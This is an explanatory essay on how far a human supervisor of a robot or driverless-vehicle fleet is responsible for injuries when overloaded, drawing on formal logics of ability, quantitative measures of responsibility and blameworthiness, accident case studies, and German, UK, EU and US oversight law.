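| The supervisor | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| helps robot 1 | safe | injures someone |
| helps robot 2 | injures someone | safe |
| helps neither | injures someone | injures someone |

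With ∧ for "and", the first line below is true and the second is false:

*⟨⟨s⟩⟩ ○ safe₁ ∧ ⟨⟨s⟩⟩ ○ safe₂*

*⟨⟨s⟩⟩ ○ (safe₁ ∧ safe₂)*

Each half of the first line is true if some strategy keeps that one robot safe, and the strategies can differ between the halves. The second line is true only if a single strategy keeps both robots safe. Similarly, a person with one stamp can post either of two letters but not both. The second line does imply the first, since anyone who can keep both robots safe can keep each of them safe.

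The gap grows with the number of robots. If ten robots call for help at once under the same conditions, the supervisor can prevent any one of the injuries, but the other nine will still happen. An investigator who writes a separate report on each of those nine could truthfully conclude every time that she could have prevented that injury. But it would be wrong to add up the reports and conclude that she could have prevented all nine, because she could not have reduced the total below nine.

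She can, however, make sure that at least one of the two robots is safe. The formula *⟨⟨s⟩⟩ ○ (safe₁ ∨ safe₂)* is true, where ∨ means "or". We can reasonably expect this much of her, and she has failed to do it if she helps neither robot.

### When ability depends on time and attention

The table of options leaves out helping both robots because the case rules it out, but the logic itself doesn't explain why. Alechina and Logan point out in *State of the Art in Logics for Verification of Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems* that models of this kind often ignore the resources that actions require. They and their colleagues had earlier added resource limits to a simpler logic of ability in *A Logic for Coalitions with Bounded Resources*, and they did the same for ATL in *Resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic*.

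Their notation adds a limit to the agent's name. If the resource is attention, and one unit is what one person can give in a minute, then helping one robot costs one unit and helping both within the minute costs two. The claims become:

| Claim | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| *⟨⟨s¹⟩⟩ ○ safe₁* | With one unit, she can keep robot 1 safe | Yes |
| *⟨⟨s¹⟩⟩ ○ safe₂* | With one unit, she can keep robot 2 safe | Yes |
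| *⟨⟨s¹⟩⟩ ○ (safe₁ ∧ safe₂)* | With one unit, she can keep both safe | No |
| *⟨⟨s²⟩⟩ ○ (safe₁ ∧ safe₂)* | With two units, she can keep both safe | Yes |

With no limit on attention, the logic reduces to ordinary ATL. An investigator can use this to separate overload from other explanations of an injury. If a robot's brakes have failed and no command will stop it, the supervisor could not have prevented the injury even with unlimited attention, so a smaller fleet would have made no difference. If she could have prevented it only with more attention than she had, overload explains the injury. If the attention she had was enough, she could have prevented it.

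Alechina and colleagues require a strategy to stay within its limit at every stage, so an agent cannot exceed it at one stage and make up for it later. This suits the supervisor's case because she can't save idle minutes for the moment when two robots need attention at once. Her total working time is therefore poor evidence of what she could have done at a given moment.

An agent may, however, produce a resource before spending it. Attention is partly like this, because a supervisor who has rested may work faster. But Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, call time a "diminishing resource", one that every action uses up and no action can produce. The 2015 logic included an idle action that used no resources, but the 2018 logic leaves it out, so a supervisor who does nothing for a minute still uses up that minute.

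This changes what cooperation can achieve. In an example from the 2015 report, an agent working alone needs three units of one resource and one unit of another to reach a goal. Two agents need only one unit of the second resource, because they can repeat a loop of actions that builds up the first. The loop saves resources but takes extra steps, so it is useless to supervisors who have only one minute.

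The 2015 logic sets one limit on a team's total spending, while the 2018 logic sets a separate limit for each member. Separate limits are the right choice for time, because two supervisors with one minute each could save both robots' victims, while one supervisor with two minutes would be too late for the second.

Time limits also show when the order of help matters. Suppose that robot 2 will injure someone after two minutes instead of one. The supervisor now has a strategy that keeps both robots safe until both have had their help:

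*⟨⟨s²⟩⟩ (safe₁ ∧ safe₂) U (helped₁ ∧ helped₂)*,

where the limit is two minutes of her time and *U* means "until". The claim is true, but only because she can start with robot 1. If she starts with robot 2, robot 1 injures someone a minute later. In this version she could have prevented both injuries, and she lost that ability through her own choice.

An investigator could in principle check such claims by computer. Every action uses up time, so every course of action ends, and a program can search them all. Alechina and Logan show that a program can therefore settle some questions that would otherwise be unsolvable in general, including questions about agents who cannot see everything. The search can still be large, since ten robots can be helped in about 3.6 million different orders.

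What the supervisor could see matters as much as how much time she had. Suppose only one of the two robots has stopped, and her display doesn't show which. Whichever it is, some action would save its victim. But no single course of action is sure to work, because she must act the same way in situations she can't tell apart. Someone who later reads the log can see which command would have worked, but at the time she could only have guessed.

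Ability in ATL is also all or nothing. A strategy that would save a robot's victim 95 times in 100 does not count, because it might fail. Real supervisors act under uncertainty, so assessing their responsibility requires a measure that comes in degrees.

### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote made a difference. The degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome is

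*1 / (k + 1)*,

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. Each winning vote therefore scores 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide. An act that is not a cause of the outcome scores 0.

Suppose the supervisor helps robot 1, and robot 2 injures someone. If the outcome is defined as "robot 2 injured someone", it depends on her choice without any other change, so her degree of responsibility is 1.

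She would also score 1 for the outcome "some robot injured someone", though the reasoning is more difficult. If she had helped robot 2, robot 1 would have injured someone, so the outcome would still have occurred. But under the definition, an assessor can change her choice while holding other facts fixed, including the fact that robot 1 injured nobody. Then she helps robot 2, robot 1 stays safe without help, and nobody gets hurt, so the outcome depends on her choice.

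That situation contradicts the case, in which a robot without help always injures someone. Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of the definition that excludes such unreasonable settings. Under that version she scores 0 for "some robot injured someone", which is more sensible.

They also define a person's degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by their probability. In a firing squad of ten, where one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the person with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the supervisor had good reason to think that robot 2 had a 60% chance of recovering by itself, her degree of blame for its injury is 0.4.

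Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which a version of Chockler and Halpern's model was better than two simpler models at predicting how people assign responsibility within groups. These experiments only indirectly support applying the measure to a supervisor, because they involved groups that produce one result together rather than a person who must choose between two robots.

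### Blameworthiness, beliefs and costs

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include both. They compare what a person did with each alternative:

*blameworthiness = [P(outcome if she acts as she did) − P(outcome if she takes the alternative)] × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N*.

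A negative difference in probability counts as 0, and so does a negative extra cost. The assessor chooses *N*, which must be larger than any of the costs. A larger *N* gives costs less weight. The final score is the highest score for any alternative.

The score measures blameworthiness for a particular outcome. In one example, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it is blameworthy for the sixth death but not for the other five, which would have happened anyway. If pulling the lever has no downside, the score for the sixth death is 0.8.

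If all of the supervisor's options are equally costly, her scores are:

| Outcome | She helps robot 1 | She helps neither |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 injures someone | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 2 injures someone | 1 | 1 |
| At least one robot injures someone | 0 | 0 |
| Both robots injure someone | 0 | 1 |

A supervisor who spent the whole minute helping robot 1 scores the same for the injury robot 2 caused as one who sat and watched. To distinguish them, an assessor has to look at the outcomes the second supervisor could have avoided.

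The busy supervisor helped robot 1, and robot 2 injured someone. She could have helped robot 2 only by letting robot 1 injure someone instead. If an assessor counts both injuries, the two choices have equal costs and her score for robot 2 stays at 1. If the assessor counts only the injury robot 1 would have caused, as a cost of 10, and sets *N* at 20, her score falls to 0.5.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that a full moral judgement depends on causation and intention as well as this score. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. The supervisor would have helped robot 1 even if robot 2 had been certain to cause no injury, so she did not intend the injury it caused. Likewise, by their definitions, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death but did not intend it.

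The probabilities can be those the supervisor should have assigned given the information available to her, even if she actually assigned different ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read a drug's warnings by what the warnings said, even if the doctor honestly thought the drug was safe. Likewise, being unaware of the danger would not excuse a supervisor who ignored a clear alert from robot 2. But if nothing on her screen had suggested more than a 10% chance that robot 2 needed help, her score for its injury would be 0.1.

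Two supervisors can also each score low for an injury that they could have prevented together, if each expects the other to act. Suppose that they share a queue, and both go to robot 1 because each is 90% sure that the other will take robot 2. Each scores only 0.1 for the injury that robot 2 causes, but the pair scores 1 because they could have taken one robot each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem among fishermen who empty a fishery because each expects the others to overfish, and they leave open how to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. A team of supervisors can address the problem in practice by assigning each request to one person, so that nobody can reasonably expect someone else to take it.

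### The human share in a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of a system's behaviour comes from the person and how much from the automation. Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Z* is what the system finally does, and *Y* is everything that the automation has sensed, worked out and recommended, then

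*human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)*,

where *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about *Z*, and *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*.

Let *Z* be the robot that the supervisor helps, and suppose software recommends robot 1 and robot 2 equally often. If she always follows the recommendation, anyone who knows it knows her choice, so her share is 0. If she ignores it, her share is 1. If she departs from it one time in ten, whichever robot it recommends, her share is 0.47.

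The outcome "some robot injures someone" has no score. When both robots call, this outcome is certain, so there is no uncertainty for her or the software to resolve, and the formula divides 0 by 0.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to weapons that identify targets and need a person's approval to fire. When the automation was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the human share of responsibility fell below 20%, because a rational operator mostly relied on the automation. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. A supervisor's share would fall in the same way if software ranked robots by urgency better than she could, even if she pressed the button every time.

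A company could estimate this share from its own records. Douer and Meyer's follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), calculates a "measured responsibility" from people's observed behaviour. Records of how often a supervisor departs from the software's advice would show whether she really chooses which robot to help.

But the share doesn't measure how well she chooses. A supervisor has a share of 1 if she tosses a coin to decide which robot to help, and a share of 0 if she always goes to the robot nearest a child and the software already ranks robots that way. The model also leaves out time, so a supervisor with seconds to decide would get the same share as one with an hour if their pattern of choices were the same. Douer and Meyer leave the limits of human capacity to future work.

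### Which outcome should an assessor use?

For a supervisor who helps robot 1, the three measures give:

| Measure | "Robot 2 injured someone" | "Some robot injured someone" |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 | 0, if the assessor excludes impossible settings |
| Blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 1 | 0 |
| Human share (Douer and Meyer) | 0 if she always follows the software, 1 if she ignores it | No value |

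Both descriptions of the outcome are true, and people have good reasons for using each. The person injured by robot 2 wants to know why nobody helped that robot, and a safety manager wants to know whether better work by the supervisor would have prevented injuries overall.

The first description is a poor test of whether the supervisor did anything wrong. However well she works, one robot will injure someone, and if she acts freely she will score 1, the highest score, on the first two measures for that robot. Since even the best possible conduct gets that score, it can't show that she was at fault. She should have to explain why she helped robot 1 first, but the score is no reason to expect a bad explanation.

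The second description can be too broad. Suppose that robot 1 would kill someone and robot 2 would only bruise someone. "Some robot injured someone" is true whichever robot the supervisor stops, so she would score 0 if she prevented the bruise and allowed the death. With "someone died" as the outcome, she would score 1. An assessor therefore has to include in the description everything that made one choice better than another, and nothing else. Naming the robot adds a detail that has no moral importance if both robots posed the same danger.

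### One late request and a month of them

In the two-robot case, the supervisor knows exactly what will happen, but usually she knows only the probabilities. With ten example robots, 39% of requests wait more than 2 minutes even if she handles them in order and never pauses. We assume for now that no other way of working would do better.

If 39% of the supervisor's requests are late over a long period, she is not to blame for that rate, because she could not have lowered it. If 45% are late, she may be responsible for the extra six percentage points, but not for the other 39, which would have occurred under any supervisor.

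The rate is only a rough guide to whether better work would have prevented a particular late request. If it would have prevented 6 of every 45 late requests without making any others late, the chance that it would have prevented this one is about 13%. Her log may show whether she could have prevented it. If she was free for a minute while the robot waited, she could probably have reached it in time. If she was busy throughout with robots that had stopped earlier, the queue caused the delay.

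The log will often also support the claim that she could have helped this robot first. A robot moved to the front of the queue waits only for the current job to finish. In a fleet of ten, it would be late about 10% of the time instead of 39%, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition she scores 0.29 for not putting it first. Every other request that day has a similar score, but she can't put them all first. If an assessor adds up these scores over a shift, the total will be large even if she worked perfectly.

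Douer and Meyer's measure attributes to the person all the uncertainty that the automation leaves unexplained, so it isn't clearly better suited to the overall rate, even though it averages over future events instead of explaining one that has already happened. Whether a request is late depends largely on when other robots stop. If an assessor leaves those times out, the measure attributes all the uncertainty about lateness to the supervisor, and her share is 1. If the assessor includes those times and the lengths of the jobs, and the supervisor helps robots in order, her share is 0.

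The rate also varies by chance. The ten robots in the example make about 400 requests in an eight-hour shift. If late requests were independent, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 2.4 percentage points in either direction. The real variation would be wider, because one long job can make several robots late. A rate of 45% in a single shift may therefore be bad luck, but the same rate over several months would be hard to explain by chance.

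Even in a small fleet, late requests are not a sign of fault. With three robots, only 3% of requests wait more than 2 minutes, but a shift has about 140 requests, so on average four or five will be late. An employer who disciplined supervisors for every late request would discipline even a good one almost every day.

The assumption that 39% is the best possible rate also needs checking, because the figure comes from helping robots in the order they stopped. A supervisor who skipped robots that were already late and went to those she could still reach in time might miss fewer deadlines, but the late robots would wait even longer. It would be unfair to hold her to that lower rate if her instructions were to help robots in order. She should be compared with a competent supervisor who had the same instructions and information.

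### Order, needless delay and unreported overload

These results suggest that an overloaded supervisor should answer for the order in which she helped the robots, any needless delay, and any failure to report that she had too many, since each can affect how much harm the fleet does. If she ordered her work, avoided delay and reported the overload as well as could reasonably be expected, she could not have prevented the harm that remains, even if she could have prevented any one injury by allowing another.

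The order in which a supervisor helps robots matters when some are more dangerous than others. Suppose she can see that, without help, robot 1 has a 20% chance of injuring someone and robot 2 has a 90% chance. If she helps robot 1, the chance that someone gets hurt is 90%, and if she helps robot 2, it is 20%. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, her degree of blameworthiness for an injury is therefore 0.7 if she helps robot 1. If the robots are equally dangerous, it is 0 whichever she helps, and having seen one first is enough reason to choose it.

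But comparing robots takes time. In the two-robot case, a supervisor who spends ten seconds deciding has only 50 left, which is too few to save anyone. So it would be wrong to judge her by the order an investigator worked out in an afternoon. She should answer for ignoring a difference that was obvious at a glance, or for breaking a sensible rule she had learned in advance.

The case is less clear if the order came from a rule or from software. Douer and Meyer's measure assigns a share of 0 to a supervisor who always obeys. But if she could see that robot 2 was about to hit someone, and she had the authority to override the software, she could have prevented the injury. Blameworthiness is the better measure here, because it compares what she did with what she could have done. It can also account for the penalty for disobeying. If that penalty was 5, on a scale where *N* is 10, her score falls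 from 0.7 to 0.35. If she had no way to override the software, she had no alternative, and the question becomes whether whoever set the rule could have prevented the injury.

People may be too quick to excuse a supervisor who follows the usual order. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that ideas of what is normal affect what people call a cause. An investigator might therefore notice an injury that followed a departure from the usual order and miss one that followed from keeping to it. A fair investigator has to ask in both cases whether another order was visibly better at the time.

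Blaming a supervisor for needless delay is easier to justify, since the delay usually helps nobody. It can also do more damage than it seems to. If four robots are waiting and the supervisor pauses for 30 seconds, all four wait 30 seconds longer, and so does any robot that stops before the queue clears.

But some pauses in the log are useful. The supervisor may be checking a robot that has sent no alert, or working out what has happened to the next one in the queue. If continuous work slows her down, a short rest may reduce the total delay. A company that counts every second without a command as idle time will blame supervisors for careful checking. A pause is needless only if giving the next command sooner would have lowered the risk of harm, including the risk later in the shift.

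The third ground is that she could have reported the overload. She can't save everyone once two robots have called at the same time, but she may have been able to an hour earlier, if a report would have brought in a second supervisor or taken some of the robots off the road. Whether she could have prevented the harm therefore depends on which moment we consider.

How much a report is worth depends on the employer. Suppose that the company would respond to a report by reducing her fleet from ten robots to five, which would cut the share of late requests from 39% to 9%:

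| Chance that the company acts on a report | Expected share of late requests if she reports | Blameworthiness for each later late request if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 24% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.03 |
| 0% | 39% | 0 |

If she might lose her job for reporting, her score is even lower. A company that ignores or punishes reports therefore has little reason to complain that she never made one.

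She also has to be able to recognise the overload. Even with ten robots she has some free time, so she may not feel overworked. Unless her screen shows how long each robot has waited, she may not know that two requests in five are late. An assessor can hold her responsible for not knowing this only if she had some way to find out. No one should expect her to write a report while two robots need her, since that would leave her no time to help them. She can report before the shift or after a surge, or press a single button during one.

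Taking the job makes a supervisor somewhat more responsible for late responses if she had a real choice and knew the risk. If she volunteers for five extra robots to earn a bonus, knowing that she will answer many of their requests late, she could have declined, much as a drunk driver had a choice before the first drink. Taking the job adds little to her responsibility if the company assigned the robots and gave her no figures on how long they would wait. She is then responsible for her decisions during the shift, but someone else chose the number of robots.

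## Who answers when one person is given too many systems?

A supervisor may help her ten robots in a sensible order, waste no time and report that she has too many, but one of them may still wait too long and hurt someone. She can argue that nobody could have reached them all in time. This defence rests on the principle in moral philosophy that "ought" implies "can", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it.

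According to the argument from inability, a person is to blame for a harm only if she failed in a duty, and she has no duty to do what she can't do. If so, when robots need more help than one supervisor can give in time, she has no duty to help them all, and the harm that results from the shortfall is not her fault.

Inability excuses a supervisor only if it explains what happened. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be to blame for something they could not have avoided, if they would have done it anyway and whatever made it unavoidable played no part. Suppose a supervisor falls asleep at her desk just as a broken radio link cuts off all her robots, and someone is injured. She could not have intervened, but the link isn't the reason she didn't, so it doesn't excuse her sleeping on duty, even if an assessor decides that the injury would have happened anyway.

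### If she accepted the load

One reply is that she should not have taken ten robots. People can't normally excuse a failure by pointing to an inability they chose. Philosophers call this "tracing" because it traces blame from the failure back to an earlier decision.

Even if she had a real choice and knew the risk, tracing also requires that a refusal would have made a difference. Suppose she and a colleague have five of the example robots each, and the company offers her five more. With five robots she would answer about 20 requests a shift more than 2 minutes late, and with ten, nearly 160. If the company would otherwise leave the extra robots in the depot, accepting them adds nearly 140 late answers a shift. But if it would otherwise give them to her colleague, the two supervisors will give about 180 late answers between them whether or not she accepts.

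The supervisor's consent may weaken her own complaint about the workload, but it doesn't bind a pedestrian injured by a robot, who never agreed to the arrangement. Whoever offered her the robots also made a choice, usually with better data, and blaming her doesn't make them any less to blame.

A supervisor who knowingly takes on too many robots loses part of her excuse, but her fault is in accepting them. It would be a mistake to treat each late answer as if she had seen the request and ignored it.

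### If the role carries liability without fault

People in some roles are held responsible for harm even if they were careful. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The anthropologist Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that courts have consistently upheld this authority as the basis of liability. A company might argue that someone who supervises a fleet should be held responsible in the same way.

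Someone can owe compensation without deserving blame, so this reply doesn't refute the argument from inability. It raises the separate question of who should pay. The usual case for liability without fault is that the person who pays also profits from the risk, can insure against it, and can reduce it by doing less of the risky activity. These conditions fit a fleet owner much better than a waged supervisor.

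Who pays for damage can also affect the size of the fleet. In the example, raising one supervisor's fleet from five robots to ten adds about 26 hours of robot work to an eight-hour shift, along with the 140 or so late answers. Suppose that an hour of robot work earns $20 and that a late answer causes an average of $5 of damage to other people. The extra robots then earn about $510 a shift and cause about $690 of damage. The company will leave them in the depot if it has to pay for the damage, but it will make more money by sending them out if the supervisor is liable instead.

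### If the limit is only a probability

Nobody can say exactly which extra robot overloads a supervisor. In the example fleet, the share of requests that wait more than 2 minutes is 3% with three robots and rises gradually as more are added. Any one late answer could have happened in a smaller fleet, so it might seem that no single injury was clearly beyond her capacity to prevent.

A supervisor can have a valid excuse even if nobody knows exactly how many robots one person can handle. If the log shows that she was busy with other robots the whole time, she could not have helped this one without leaving another, whatever the fleet's theoretical capacity. Some fleets are also clearly small enough for one person and others clearly too large, such as a fleet of twenty robots, where 98% of requests are late.

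It is harder to decide how far the company is responsible for one late answer. Suppose that it should have assigned no more than three robots, and that the extra ones only add late answers to those that would have happened anyway. The probability that the extra robots caused a particular late answer is then

*1 − (late share with three robots) / (actual late share)*.

| Robots assigned | Requests that wait over 2 minutes | Probability that the extra robots caused a given late answer |
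|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 44% |
| 5 | 9% | 64% |
| 10 | 39% | 92% |

In many countries, a person who sues for an injury must show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused it. If a court had only these figures, a company that assigned five robots would lose every case, including the 36% in which the answer would have been late anyway. A company that assigned four would win every case, although overload caused 44% of its late answers. Lawsuits over single injuries may therefore never catch a slight overload, however many people it harms, but a regulator can catch it by checking the overall rate.

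### Who decided the load?

The supervisor's load depends on other people's decisions. A manager chooses how many robots each supervisor gets. Engineers decide how uncertain a robot must be before it asks for help, which affects the request rate. They also design the fallback, which is what a robot does while it waits for an answer. Each of these decisions could reduce the 39% of requests that wait too long in a fleet of ten:

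| Change | Requests that wait too long |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| The manager assigns five robots instead of ten | 9% |
| The robots work twice as long between requests | 14% |
| Stopped robots go somewhere they can safely wait 10 minutes | under 1% |

The safer fallback helps most, and it requires no extra staff. An investigator should therefore ask why the stopped robot was dangerous, as well as why nobody responded when it stopped. The supervisor usually can't make a stopped robot safer, and the manager may not be able to either if the company bought its robots from someone else.

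### What could they have known?

A manager could say, with some justification, that nobody knows the right number. Bogg and Birrell found that earlier estimates ranged from 2 to 12 vehicles per person. In the example fleet, the number ranges from one robot to thirteen depending on the deadline, while the fan-out formula gives ten for every deadline. Crandall and Cummings's experiment suggests that a small trial can mislead a company about a larger fleet.

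A company that is uncertain has reason to measure the waits in its working fleet, though, and this doesn't take long. Ten example robots send about 400 requests in a shift. If 39% of those requests are late, one shift's log is enough to show that the true figure is far above 5%. A company can cite uncertainty to defend the number it chose for the first day, but not to defend keeping that number for a month. Outsiders can't make the same check on robotaxi fleets while the companies withhold their request rates.

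A company has a better excuse for failing to foresee rare events, since they don't show up in ordinary shifts. But operators of driverless cars can no longer claim that they didn't foresee a power cut causing much of a fleet to request help at once, because that happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Moral crumple zones

The public may blame the supervisor even when managers and engineers made the decisions that mattered. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

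Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Nothing in the control room directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers reported the accident as human error.

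Elish finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

The way regulators certify autopilots makes this outcome more likely. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the pilot then fails, officially only the pilot has failed.

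The problem is worse in a fleet. Suppose each robot passes a safety test in which it stops, alerts the supervisor and allows a minute for a response. Ten robots can all pass, because in every test the supervisor has nothing else to do. In service, all ten may need the supervisor during the same minute. The supervisor will then appear to have failed, even though every robot worked as designed. Testing robots one at a time can't reveal this problem, so someone has to test the whole fleet together with its staff.

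People don't always blame the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians had had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident. Operators also seem more exposed to blame if they had some sign of the problem. A fleet supervisor would be exposed for both reasons, because an injury in the street can be news within hours and her screen may have shown the robot's request.

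These cases show that operators can be blamed unfairly, but not how often this happens. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, studied mainly American attitudes, and did not examine legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 made real mistakes, so the unfairness was in how much of the blame they received. A supervisor who failed only because they were at full capacity would have a stronger complaint.

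### When several people are responsible, or nobody seems to be

Two people can each be fully to blame for an injury if either could have prevented it by behaving properly. Suppose a manager assigned a supervisor ten robots despite knowing how long they would wait for help, she was watching a film when one of them signalled for it, and someone was injured. The manager's fault doesn't excuse the supervisor, and he remains just as much to blame if she admits hers. A court may still divide the compensation between them, since the injured person should receive it only once.

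Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably. Suppose a manager measures the request rate carefully and assigns five robots to each supervisor, so that 9% of requests are late. A few months later, engineers make the robots more cautious, so the robots ask for help twice as often and late requests rise to 21%. The engineers wanted to make each robot safer, the manager relied on good data, and the supervisor works as fast as anyone could.

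Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. In the example, however, the problem is that nobody had the job of checking how long robots wait after a software change. If the company had given a manager that job, with the power to take robots out of service, that manager would be responsible for missing the rise to 21%. Because it didn't, the people who run the company are responsible for the omission. They knew that the load depends on both software and staffing, and that different departments control them.

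### What the law requires

A law can limit the number of systems one person supervises, require a company to prove that it has enough staff, or only require that the staff be competent. It can also settle in advance who pays for any harm.

| Rules | Systems per person | Staffing | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | No number | The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone does the technical supervisor's job | The keeper, even without fault; the technical supervisor for her own fault |
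| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No number | Left to regulations and licence conditions | The licensed operator, and the company authorised for the self-driving system |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No number | Competent, trained people with authority and support | The system's provider and the organisation using it |
| US, Part 107 for small drones | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver | A certified pilot for each flight | The remote pilot in command |
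| US, Part 108 for drones (proposed) | More than one | Qualified staff who are fit for duty | Mainly the operating company |
| California, motor vehicle department's rules | No number | The company describes how it assigns remote drivers and manages fatigue | The company |
| California, SB 1246 (from July 2028) | No number | Enough communications capacity, and technicians sent at once | The company |

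Only the US rule for small drones sets how many systems one person may supervise. None of the other rules requires a company to prove that its supervisors can answer a given share of requests by a deadline.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company, must ensure that someone carries out these tasks. *StVG Novelle* (2021), a legal commentary, notes that the law places its duties mainly on keepers instead of drivers, and that a private person could hardly fulfil them.

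German law has long made keepers pay for injuries their vehicles cause, even if the keepers did nothing wrong. A research paper for the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, treats the technical supervisor as a new party who can also be held liable. She is liable only if she was at fault, so she may escape liability if she was given more vehicles than she could supervise, but the keeper who gave them to her is still liable.

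The Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875*, the committee report on the bill, defines the fallback as a low-risk state in which the vehicle stands still in the safest possible place. The vehicle can stop there by itself, without waiting in traffic for a supervisor's answer. Someone must then remove it from the road *unverzüglich*, which German civil law defines as "without culpable delay". Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), an industry association paper, asks for a workable interpretation of this duty. Under the civil law definition, a supervisor who is busy with another vehicle may not be in breach. A company that employs too few people to clear its vehicles would find it harder to argue that the delay was not culpable.

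The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between organisations. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's guide, an authorised entity is responsible for how each vehicle drives. If no one on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that the operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, and may face fines or other civil sanctions for breaking the licensing rules.

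The Act does not specify how many vehicles each employee may oversee. Regulations may require an operator to follow conditions attached to its licence, so a licence could set that number or a deadline. The licensing section was not in force when the Act passed, and the details depend on regulations.

Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects a "user-in-charge" from prosecution for the way a vehicle drives itself. But the Act defines this person as someone in the vehicle, so the protection doesn't cover a supervisor in a control room. She may not need it if she only responds to the vehicle's prompts, because a court may decide that she wasn't driving. The argument that she wasn't driving is much weaker if she steers a stuck car by remote control.

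### The EU AI Act

Once they apply, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will govern human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and stop it. Article 26 will require organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

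"Effectively" could imply a limit on workload, since nobody can effectively oversee a hundred systems that each need constant attention. "Support" might include having enough colleagues. But neither article sets a maximum number of systems, so regulators or courts would have to decide how many are too many.

Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't limit how many matches one person may check in an hour, so two overloaded people could both approve a match without looking at it properly.

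The Act allows fines against providers and users, and leaves compensation for victims to other laws. Separate EU rules set most safety requirements for cars and aircraft, so Articles 14 and 26 will affect supervisors of office software more than supervisors of robotaxis.

### US drone rules

Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones, a person may pilot only one drone at a time without a waiver. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* notes that the remote pilot in command is responsible for compliance. The limit fits a pilot who has to keep the drone in sight and may have to steer it, but it doesn't account for neglect time, so a drone that can fly alone for an hour counts the same as one that needs constant control.

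The FAA has proposed rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. According to AirData's *Part 108*, a "flight coordinator" would monitor flights and intervene when necessary, and could oversee several aircraft. The FAA argues, in a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), that flight coordinators should not need a pilot's certificate because the drones will largely fly themselves.

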